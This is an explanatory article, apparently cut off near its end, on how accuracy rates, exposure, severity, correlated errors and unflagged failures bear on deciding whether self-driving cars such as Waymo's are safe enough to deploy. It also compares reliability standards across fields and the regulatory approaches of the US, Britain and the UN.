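# When a mostly reliable system is safe enough to deploy: accuracy, unflagged errors and rare failures in self-driving cars

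## What an accuracy rate says and what it leaves out

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred those cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

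The two findings are compatible. The first is an average over many miles, and the human figures used in it cover only surface streets. The second concerns a particular situation on freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes Waymo as saying that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they could not have changed a crash average.

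Whenever a system is right almost all the time but its rare errors can injure someone, a regulator, operator or buyer has to decide whether to let it run. The figure they most often have is some form of accuracy, which is useful, but estimating how many people the system will hurt requires several other quantities. Self-driving cars are a good case for learning them, because companies must report their crashes and the cars now drive enough for the crash data to be informative.

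### From accuracy to expected harm

A system's accuracy rate is the share of decisions, cases or miles that it handles correctly. Its failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind per unit of use, such as per million miles or per hour. The failure rate therefore depends on what counts as a failure. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines a crash in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Under this definition, a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything has not crashed. Counting entry into a closed work zone as the failure would give a different rate for the same car over the same miles, and possibly a different verdict on whether it is safe enough to deploy.

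Exposure is the amount of use, in miles, hours or encounters. It turns a rate into a number of events:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. The company reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. At that rate, the fleet would be in about 2.7 such crashes a week.

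The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the newspaper's own analysis of federal data showed fewer crashes per million miles. The count helps a hospital plan its emergency room, but a passenger choosing a ride needs the rate, because a count alone doesn't show how safe a car is. NHTSA's web page of crash reports, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure, since companies need not tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles.

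Percentages also make large differences between very low failure rates hard to notice. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes, the rate for human drivers on comparable roads, is 3.77 per million miles. As an accuracy rate per mile, that is 99.9996% for the human drivers, compared with 99.99993% for Waymo. Both look flawless, although the human crash rate is more than five times Waymo's. The difference is easier to see in failures per million miles.

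The remaining factor is severity, or how bad a failure is when it happens. A count that treats all crashes alike mixes scratches with deaths. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions (leaving aside those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means a dent. At the other end, its rate for crashes with serious injury or worse is about 0.01 per million miles, or one in roughly 25 weeks at 4 million miles a week. To combine such unlike events, an analyst multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

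expected harm = sum, over all kinds of failure, of (failure rate × exposure × severity)

The arithmetic is easy, but people will disagree about the weights, because no measurement can determine how many dented bumpers equal a broken leg. One way to avoid choosing weights is to give a separate rate for each grade of severity, as Waymo's page does.

Harm also depends on whether the system or a monitor detects the error in time, but an accuracy rate counts detected and undetected errors the same way. An unflagged error is one that neither the system nor any monitor signals when it happens, so nothing triggers a safe response. If mud covers a camera and the software detects the loss, the car can slow down and pull over. If the software mistakes a lane closed off by cones for an open one and nothing flags the error, the car continues at full speed.

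### Who has to catch the error

The standard scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and is published jointly by the engineering society SAE International and the standards body ISO. Level 2 is supervised driver assistance: the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must stay fully engaged at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the people inside are passengers, and no one needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within certain limits. Level 5 has no such limits.

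ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role that the design assigns to the human and the machine, regardless of what either does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level determines who is supposed to deal with errors. It does not grade the system's quality, so a Level 4 car may be less accurate than a Level 2 car.

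What an accuracy rate implies about safety depends heavily on whether a driver supervises the system. If a hypothetical system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100, one error gets through every 100,000 miles. Without the driver, every error gets through, so to match the supervised rate the software would have to make a hundredth as many errors or flag its own. A good record under supervision therefore reflects the driver and software together, and doesn't show that the software is safe alone.

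A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers built it. The ISO/SAE standard assigns each automated feature a level and, where one applies, an ODD. Its examples include a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on fully access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 feature for part of a city centre marked off on a digital map. An accuracy rate applies to the conditions in which it was measured. Hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets give weak evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and a lane closure looks different. The DMV's order made the same distinction, taking Waymo's cars off freeways but letting them continue on surface streets.

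### Why accuracies per decision do not multiply

A common shortcut is to estimate how often a car will crash from the accuracy of a single decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software examines ten camera images a second and is right about 99.99% of them. It would examine 36,000 images in an hour of driving and make 3.6 errors on average. If errors were independent, the chance of an hour without any would be 0.9999 to the power of 36,000, which is under 3%. Counting each error as an accident would then give an estimate of several crashes an hour.

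Most perception errors have no consequences, but standard scores for object detection ignore this. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They ran detection software on two public collections of recorded driving and calculated how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The exact share depends on those thresholds, and the car in a recording cannot react to its software's errors, so Kaul and colleagues offer the method for sorting errors and do not claim that it replaces tests in which the car responds.

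Others had made the same complaint earlier. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed judging a detector by how much its errors disturb the car's driving. In scenes where this measure and the usual ones disagreed, human judges sided with it 79% of the time. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and excludes from its score objects that are hidden or have little bearing on the car's plans. A detector may therefore be less dangerous than its error count suggests, but it may also be more dangerous. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a combined safety score for object and lane detection, notes that systems with high conventional scores may still make the errors that lead to severe accidents. For example, a detector that is wrong 1% of the time about distant parked cars has the same accuracy as one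 that is wrong 1% of the time about pedestrians stepping off the kerb.

The shortcut also wrongly assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. The cause of an error in one image, such as glare, rain or an unusually shaped vehicle, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom object about 20 metres ahead of the car that persisted for 19 seconds, across 39 successive frames. A frame-by-frame score counts this as 39 errors, although it is a single event on the road. In another recording, the software missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

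Correlation of this kind does not change the average number of wrong images, so the average cannot reveal it. The invented car above gets 36 images wrong in ten hours of driving. When a single image is wrong, the next one corrects it, but 36 wrong images in a row would leave the car blind for 3.6 seconds, during which it would travel about 48 metres at 30 mph.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argued in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that, where things move fast, losing an object for one long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same time. They therefore advised treating errors as a time series, and they built a simulation to study the effect. They bypassed the sensors of an open-source driving system and gave it a list of surrounding objects from which they could delete any object. The simulated car approached another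 vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light, while that vehicle randomly disappeared from the list and reappeared. They controlled the share of time the vehicle was on the list and the average time before it disappeared or reappeared. Because the timing was random, they ran each experiment at least 30 times.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a bad system look safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through the case of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, the part of the software that remembers objects from one image to the next, drops the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a poor detector missed the vehicle in one image in ten and the misses were independent, the probability of it missing the vehicle in any particular fourteen images would be 0.1 to the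 power of 14, or one in a hundred trillion. At ten images a second, the detector would seem safe for billions of hours. But a patch of glare that hides the vehicle for a second and a half would cause all fourteen misses in a row.

So the shortcut overstates the danger when it treats every wrong image as an accident, and understates it when it treats a long run of wrong images as an unlikely coincidence. *The missing link* (2021) approaches the problem through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to set an upper limit on dangerous sequences of errors, but tests of the component measure only errors in single frames. The paper proposes an explicit formula linking the two, which may differ between driving conditions because a shared cause such as rain can produce a whole sequence of errors. In the paper's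 example, repeated errors about the position of an oncoming car produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the automated car turns left across its path.

The same reasoning applies to different cars as well as successive images. Human drivers' mistakes are largely independent of one another. If three drivers each had one chance in 1,000 of mistaking a closed lane for an open one, and their errors were fully independent, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a billion. Three cars with identical software that meet the same cones are more like one driver tested three times, so the chance that all three make the mistake may be not much lower than one in 1,000. (These figures are also invented.) The three Waymo cars in the Route 101 closure fit that pattern. So do the recalls that CBS News lists, each for a fault the cars shared. They covered about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for failures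 involving stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 for failures involving ramp closures and construction zones.

A record with few failures may be less informative than it looks to whoever must approve a fleet. If errors are independent, failures occur at a fairly steady rate. But a fault shared across the fleet can cause no failures for months and then affect many cars within days, once a road crew changes how it sets out cones or the company opens service on a new type of road.

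### What an average over all miles hides

A hypothetical car drives faultlessly except near school buses. Once per 1,000 miles it meets a bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and it wrongly drives past one in ten of these buses. That is one error per 10,000 miles, so the car drives correctly on 99.99% of its miles. A fleet of these cars driving 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's scale in March 2026, would meet 4,000 stopped buses each week and wrongly pass 400 of them. The car's rates are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, but Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned failures of this kind.

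The car has two accuracy rates, 99.99% of miles and 90% of stopped school buses, and both are correct. The average over all miles is a weighted sum in which each situation counts in proportion to how common it is:

0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 90% = 99.99%

If one mile in a thousand involves a school bus, a car that could not recognise school buses and drove past every one would still be correct on 99.9% of its miles, provided it made no other mistakes. Handling every school bus perfectly would raise its accuracy rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

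A car's accuracy can also improve without its serious failures becoming less frequent. If the same car also stops too far from the kerb ten times in every 10,000 miles, its accuracy falls to 99.89% of miles. Engineers who fix this problem raise accuracy to 99.99% and can truthfully report that they have removed ten out of eleven failures, but the fleet still passes as many school buses as before.

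This matters more because rare situations are often more dangerous than common ones. School buses, work zones and emergency scenes have special traffic rules because they put people on foot where cars normally drive, whereas an error on an empty straight road usually harms no one. Suppose a child is crossing in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. The fleet then drives past a stopped bus with a child in the road about 21 times a year. A pilot project using the same cars, with the same accuracy, and driving 10,000 miles a week would illegally pass one stopped bus a week and meet a crossing child about once in 19 years.

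The 400 passes a week may also go unrecorded. If the software does not detect the stop arm, the car does not brake, call for help or log a fault. If a separate monitor caught nine out of ten of these errors in time to stop the car, 40 passes a week would remain, so the calculation should multiply rate, exposure and severity by the share of errors that nobody catches.

Averages can hide large differences even when rare events aren't the concern. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across several cities, but the rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Measuring accuracy separately in each situation helps up to a point. One can always divide situations further (school buses at dusk, school buses at dusk on a hill), until each category holds only a handful of encounters and its rate means very little. Somebody therefore has to choose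 which situations get their own rate. It makes sense to choose them by how bad an error would be, and how often a situation occurs is a poor guide to that.

### What it means to add a nine

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, one that is right 99% of the time has two, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine divides the failure rate by ten. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the nines work out as follows.

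| Accuracy per mile | Nines | One failure in | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 miles | 400,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 miles | 40,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 miles | 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 miles | 400 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 miles | 40 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1,000,000 miles | 4 |

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the work behind these digits a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first. He thought his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, with more still to go. That number is a recollection he was unsure of, not a measurement, and he did not say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else.

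If he is even roughly right, each step seems to prevent far fewer failures than the one before for the same effort. Going from one nine to two removes 360,000 of the weekly failures in the table, while going from four to five removes 360. A commuter who rides ten miles a day would meet a failure about once in three years at four nines and once in 27 years at five, too rarely to tell the two cars apart from personal experience. Across the fleet, that same step cuts failures from 400 a week to 40.

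A number of nines also needs a unit. At ten images a second, 99.99% accuracy per image means an error about every 17 minutes, while 99.99% per ten-mile trip means one bad trip in 100,000 miles. The hypothetical car with four nines per mile has only one nine for school buses, so if Karpathy's rule holds there too, most of the work on the car is still to be done.

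## Setting the failure rate that a domain requires

Four nines per mile would be far more than a film recommender needs and far too few for a driverless car. To set a requirement, start from the harm that people will tolerate and turn the formula for expected harm round:

highest tolerable failure rate = tolerable harm ÷ (exposure × severity × share of errors that nobody catches)

Suppose a regulator will tolerate one death a year from a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, or 208 million miles a year. (Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance at the average US rate.) If running a red light kills someone one time in 100, and nothing catches the error, the fleet may run 100 red lights a year, or one per 2.1 million miles. If a monitor catches nine in ten of these errors in time, the software may make one per 208,000 miles. These limits apply only if the fleet kills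 people in no other way. With twenty equally deadly kinds of error, each could happen only a twentieth as often.

### What makes a requirement strict

People can correct more errors when they have more time. A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres a second, which leaves little time to correct a driving error. Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, usually takes years to threaten a patient's sight, so a problem missed at one annual examination can often still be found at the next.

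The required failure rate also depends on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop working without hurting anyone. A lift can halt between floors, but an airliner at cruising altitude can't, so its critical systems have to keep working after a fault. A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping in a live freeway lane is more dangerous.

A system doesn't have to be as reliable on its own if an independent check can catch its errors. Software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor can be wrong more often than software that issues the diagnosis itself, provided the doctor actually checks the suggestion and doesn't make the same mistakes.

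A regulator also has to ask what the system replaces. In a clinic whose patients rarely see an eye doctor, the alternative to an eye-screening device is no examination, so even a mediocre device may help. A driverless taxi may replace a human driver, but it may also replace a bus ride or add a trip that nobody would otherwise have made.

Consent is another reason to set a stricter limit on risk to pedestrians than on risk to passengers, since passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi and pedestrians are exposed to it without having chosen to be.

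ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics, turns some of these considerations into a procedure. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (which the standard calls "exposure"), and by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm ("controllability"). Together, the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A potentially fatal fault in an everyday situation is ASIL B if nearly any driver could control it and ASIL D if hardly any could. Taking the driver out of the car can therefore raise the requirement for the same fault by two levels.

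### Requirements in different fields

| Use | Requirement or result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less | Each catastrophic failure condition, taken separately |
| Industrial safety functions in constant or frequent use (IEC 61508) | Level 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour; level 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶; level 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷; level 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Dangerous failures of one safety function |
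| Industrial safety functions needed at most once a year (IEC 61508) | From 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand at level 1, down to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at level 4 | Failures to act when needed |
| Car electronics (ISO 26262) | ASIL D: under 10⁻⁸ per hour; ASIL B and C: under 10⁻⁷; ASIL A: no figure | Random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal |
| Autonomous diabetic-eye screening (2018 trial) | Sensitivity 87.2% (target 85%); specificity 90.7% (target 82.5%) | Share of diseased patients flagged; share of healthy patients cleared |
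| Film recommendation | No safety standard | Suggestions that the viewer does not want |

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its safety integrity levels grade a single function, such as shutting off gas when the pressure rises too far. Each level permits a tenth of the failure rate of the level below, which adds a nine to the required reliability.

The eye-screening figures look lax compared with the others. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the device, then called IDx-DR. It missed about one in eight patients who had the disease in more than a mild form. At the trial's error rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the device would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 healthy people to a specialist. These errors are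 tolerable because the disease progresses slowly and patients are examined repeatedly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Khan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies and estimated a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 91%, with wide uncertainty about the sensitivity.

A film recommendation service can be useful even if viewers reject nine in ten suggestions, because they check the suggestions themselves and lose a few seconds on a bad one.

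The ASIL figures limit random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. They don't cover a camera and its software working as designed but still taking a closed lane for an open one. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers that danger. It has no table of permitted rates, so manufacturers choose and justify their own limit. The standard lists several principles for doing so, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer can reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, show that the system is at least as good as a comparable existing one, or show that it prevents more harm than it causes, which engineers call a positive risk balance. The manufacturer can also compare the added risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

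The standard gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking unnecessarily. These false brakings must not happen more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover a trillion miles a year and have 500,000 such collisions (invented numbers), the limit is one false braking per 2 million miles, or one per 4 million with a safety factor of two. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is too strict in one respect, because many false brakings cause no collision, and too lenient in another, because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

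### Human driving, converted to an hourly rate

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013, the figure in much of the literature on driverless cars. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, the conversion is:

1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 miles × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That rate is one death in about 3 million hours, or 350 years of continuous driving. NHTSA's early estimates of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025 give 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The assumed speed affects the hourly rate more than the choice of year does, since raising it from 30 to 60 mph doubles the rate.

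Aviation's 10⁻⁹ limits the rate of a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, while the human driving figure counts deaths from every cause, including drink, speeding and ice. The 330-fold difference between them therefore doesn't show how much safer than human drivers driverless cars must be to match airliners. According to the European aviation regulator's guidance, airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹.

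Even 10⁻⁷ is not comparable with the driving figure, because it counts catastrophes rather than deaths. If an airliner with 150 people aboard only just met that limit, and every catastrophe killed all of them, it would average 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour, about 46 times the figure for an hour of driving. But it would also carry all 150 people some 500 miles in that hour, so it looks far more dangerous than a car per vehicle hour and far safer per passenger mile. The aviation figure is also a design limit, whereas the driving figure is based on actual deaths.

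### The standards proposed for driving

The simplest proposal is that a driverless car should be safer than the average human driver. This sets a measurable target, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose, again with invented shares, that such drivers cover 5% of the miles and cause 40% of the deaths. Everyone else then causes 60% of the deaths over 95% of the miles, a rate per mile 37% below the average. A car 10% safer than average would then be more dangerous than a typical sober, attentive driver.

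Britain has chosen a higher standard for this reason. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and make the roads safer overall. That phrase is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on whether the cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general.

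The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) rejects a numerical safety target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. Early British fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' data are unreliable. Collision figures also become available only after the cars are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them. The consultation instead sets out ten draft principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and interacting safely with emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, using as its reference a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

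These are sound reasons for not making a crash rate the condition of entry. But the department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A test of behaviour can miss rare failures. A car that makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles would complete a 100-mile driving test without a mistake 99 times out of 100. The Act also requires the government to report every year on whether the cars achieve the intended level of safety, which seems hard to do without a number. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and the principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

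Engineering standards use a different phrase, the absence of unreasonable risk. The phrase allows for some risk, since no car is free of it, but doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) that in practice the phrase means a car is not dangerous enough for a recall. He draws a comparison with food, which may be unfit to eat even if it isn't poisonous.

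On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the rules, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence consists of a safety case, audits of the company's safety management, road, track and simulation tests, and monitoring after release.

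The rules set no failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, notes that the performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". In May 2026, Britain proposed that the official guidance should ask each manufacturer to explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would let manufacturers either compare the car with a reference driver or assess its behaviour. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different failure rates.

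The forum adopted two texts under two treaties. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. It doesn't change US law by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it into its own regulations. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 on July 30, and it gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

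### The case for releasing early

A strict requirement does harm if it keeps a safer car off the road. The best-known estimate of that harm is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research institute. They modelled road deaths if automated cars are allowed once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they are allowed only once they are nearly perfect.

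In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves describe one pair of scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than average, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, they go on sale in 2040, already nearly perfect, and reach 80% of miles in 30 years because buyers trust them sooner. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. Early release saved more lives than waiting in most of them in the near term and in all of them in the long term.

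Very little of the benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer at the start. With 37,000 US road deaths a year, automated cars that drove 1% of all miles and were 10% safer would save about 37 lives a year. Most of the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are much safer and drive most of the miles. The argument therefore depends on early release making that happen sooner, either because the cars learn from wide use or because buyers need decades to adopt them whenever sales begin. If a company could learn nearly as much from a small, closely watched fleet, selling to everyone at 10% safer would save fewer lives than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the 10% figure is known, but proving such a small reduction in deaths would require driving an enormous number of miles.

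Kalra and Groves did not recommend release at 10% without reservation. Kalra said that the right answer was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any delay. (RAND also disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up working on autonomous vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

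The public's demands are therefore relevant to the number of lives saved. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed people in China about the traffic risks they would accept. The answers implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Applied to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would be 0.22 to 0.27. One explanation for such demands, given by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) in *How safe is safe enough?*, is that most people think they drive better than average, so they expect a car that is only slightly better than average to drive worse than they do.

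Participants in British studies were less demanding. In workshops for the Department for Transport, they gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and more once they understood that it required better driving than average. The department also cites a study by the consultancy DG Cities in which many respondents did not treat safety as a priority, though a standard above careful and competent could still raise public support significantly. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how people will react to an actual death, so a regulator shouldn't treat "four to five times" as a precise requirement. But the surveys suggest that a car that only just met RAND's 10% threshold would disappoint many road users.

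### Whether a better average is enough

Koopman's main objection is to relying on an average at all, however low. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, set out this objection in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that a driverless car should reduce total harm, but deny that this is enough. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly calls avoiding an increase in net harm "table stakes, not the final word".

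One concern is that total risk can fall while shifting onto particular people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 50, 30 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians would be 50% more likely to be killed, and they would gain none of the convenience of riding in the cars.

Their other concern is that judging a driverless car by its average record would excuse negligence. A human who kills someone by running a red light cannot use twenty years of careful driving as a defence. One alternative in the legal literature is to judge each crash separately. The maker would not be liable if the car did as much to avoid the harm as an attentive, unimpaired human would have done.

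Koopman applies the same reasoning to patterns of failure. In a talk, Koopman (2024) defined risk to include patterns of losses as well as single losses, and how much a pattern matters to the people affected. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. By his account, Waymo maintained that its cars had been better than humans from the start. Nobody had been hurt, so an injury rate would not have included these incidents.

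A reader objected in a comment on that article that driverless cars may be worth adopting even if they are worse in a few rare situations, provided they are much safer overall and many fewer people die as a result. The reader added that human drivers commit traffic violations every day. In the invented city above, rejecting the driverless cars would save 10 pedestrians a year, but 60 other people would die. Anyone who thinks total deaths should never decide the matter has to accept that result.

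The reply is strongest when the only choice is between the faulty cars and no cars, but operators often have other options. They can keep the cars away from school buses, put safety drivers in them at certain hours, or suspend service in one area until they fix the fault. According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused. Accepting would have given up only the benefit of running the cars during those hours, and a good average safety record could not have justified keeping the fault for the rest of the day. A company can also be held liable for individual crashes despite a good average. It can pay for a negligent death while its cars keep running, although heavy damages might slow the release of cars that save lives.

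A more practical difficulty with separate limits is that almost any new car will be worse than human drivers for some group or in some situation. The draft British principles address this by stating that automated cars should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which permits small increases but leaves the regulator to decide what counts as disproportionate. A usable requirement would probably limit deaths and serious injuries per million miles, set separate limits for groups such as pedestrians, and add limits per encounter for a few situations where the law already demands special care. For the school bus, the limit would be the share of stopped buses that careful human drivers illegally pass. The hypothetical car that passes one in ten would have to meet this limit however well it drove on the other 999 miles in every thousand.

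## Checking whether the system flags its own errors

A driverless car has no driver to catch its errors, so the system has to detect when it may be wrong and respond safely, sometimes with advice from remote staff.

### From an error to its consequences

Suppose a car's software takes a closed lane for an open one. A second sensor or a monitoring program may detect the mistake, or at least register doubt. That should trigger a safe fallback, which is what a system does when it detects that it cannot continue: slow down, pull over, stop, or wait for an answer from a person. The fallback then works or fails. The car ends up in the closed lane if nothing flags the error, or if something flags it and the fallback fails. As a formula:

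errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share of errors flagged × share of fallbacks that work)

If a system flags 90% of its errors and its fallback works for 90% of those, it handles 81% of its errors safely and fails to handle the other 19%. Even if it flagged every error, it would still fail to handle 10%. A flag also has to come in time, so an error that the software detects after the car has driven past the cones counts as unflagged.

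A less accurate system can therefore be safer. Suppose system A is wrong in 1% of cases and flags 95% of its errors, while system B is wrong in 0.1% of cases and flags none of them. In 100,000 cases, A makes 1,000 errors and flags 950, leaving 50 unflagged. B makes 100 errors, all unflagged. If A's fallbacks always work, A lets through half as many errors as B, even though it makes ten times as many.

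But fallbacks sometimes fail. Each percentage point added to their failure rate lets through another 9.5 of A's errors, and A loses its advantage once more than about 5.3% of its fallbacks fail.

A will also raise some false flags, meaning warnings about decisions that were right. If it flags 2% of its 99,000 correct decisions, it produces 1,980 false flags, about twice as many as real ones. Each triggers a fallback that the car did not need, and a needless stop just past a bend can endanger people who were safe a moment before. Assume for simplicity that fallbacks fail equally often after real and false flags, and that a failed fallback is as bad as an unflagged error:

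dangerous outcomes = unflagged errors + (real flags + false flags) × share of fallbacks that fail

The results per 100,000 cases, rounded, are as follows.

| Fallbacks that fail | A without false flags | A with 2% false flags | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 60 | 79 | 100 |
| 2% | 69 | 109 | 100 |
| 5% | 98 | 197 | 100 |
| 10% | 145 | 343 | 100 |

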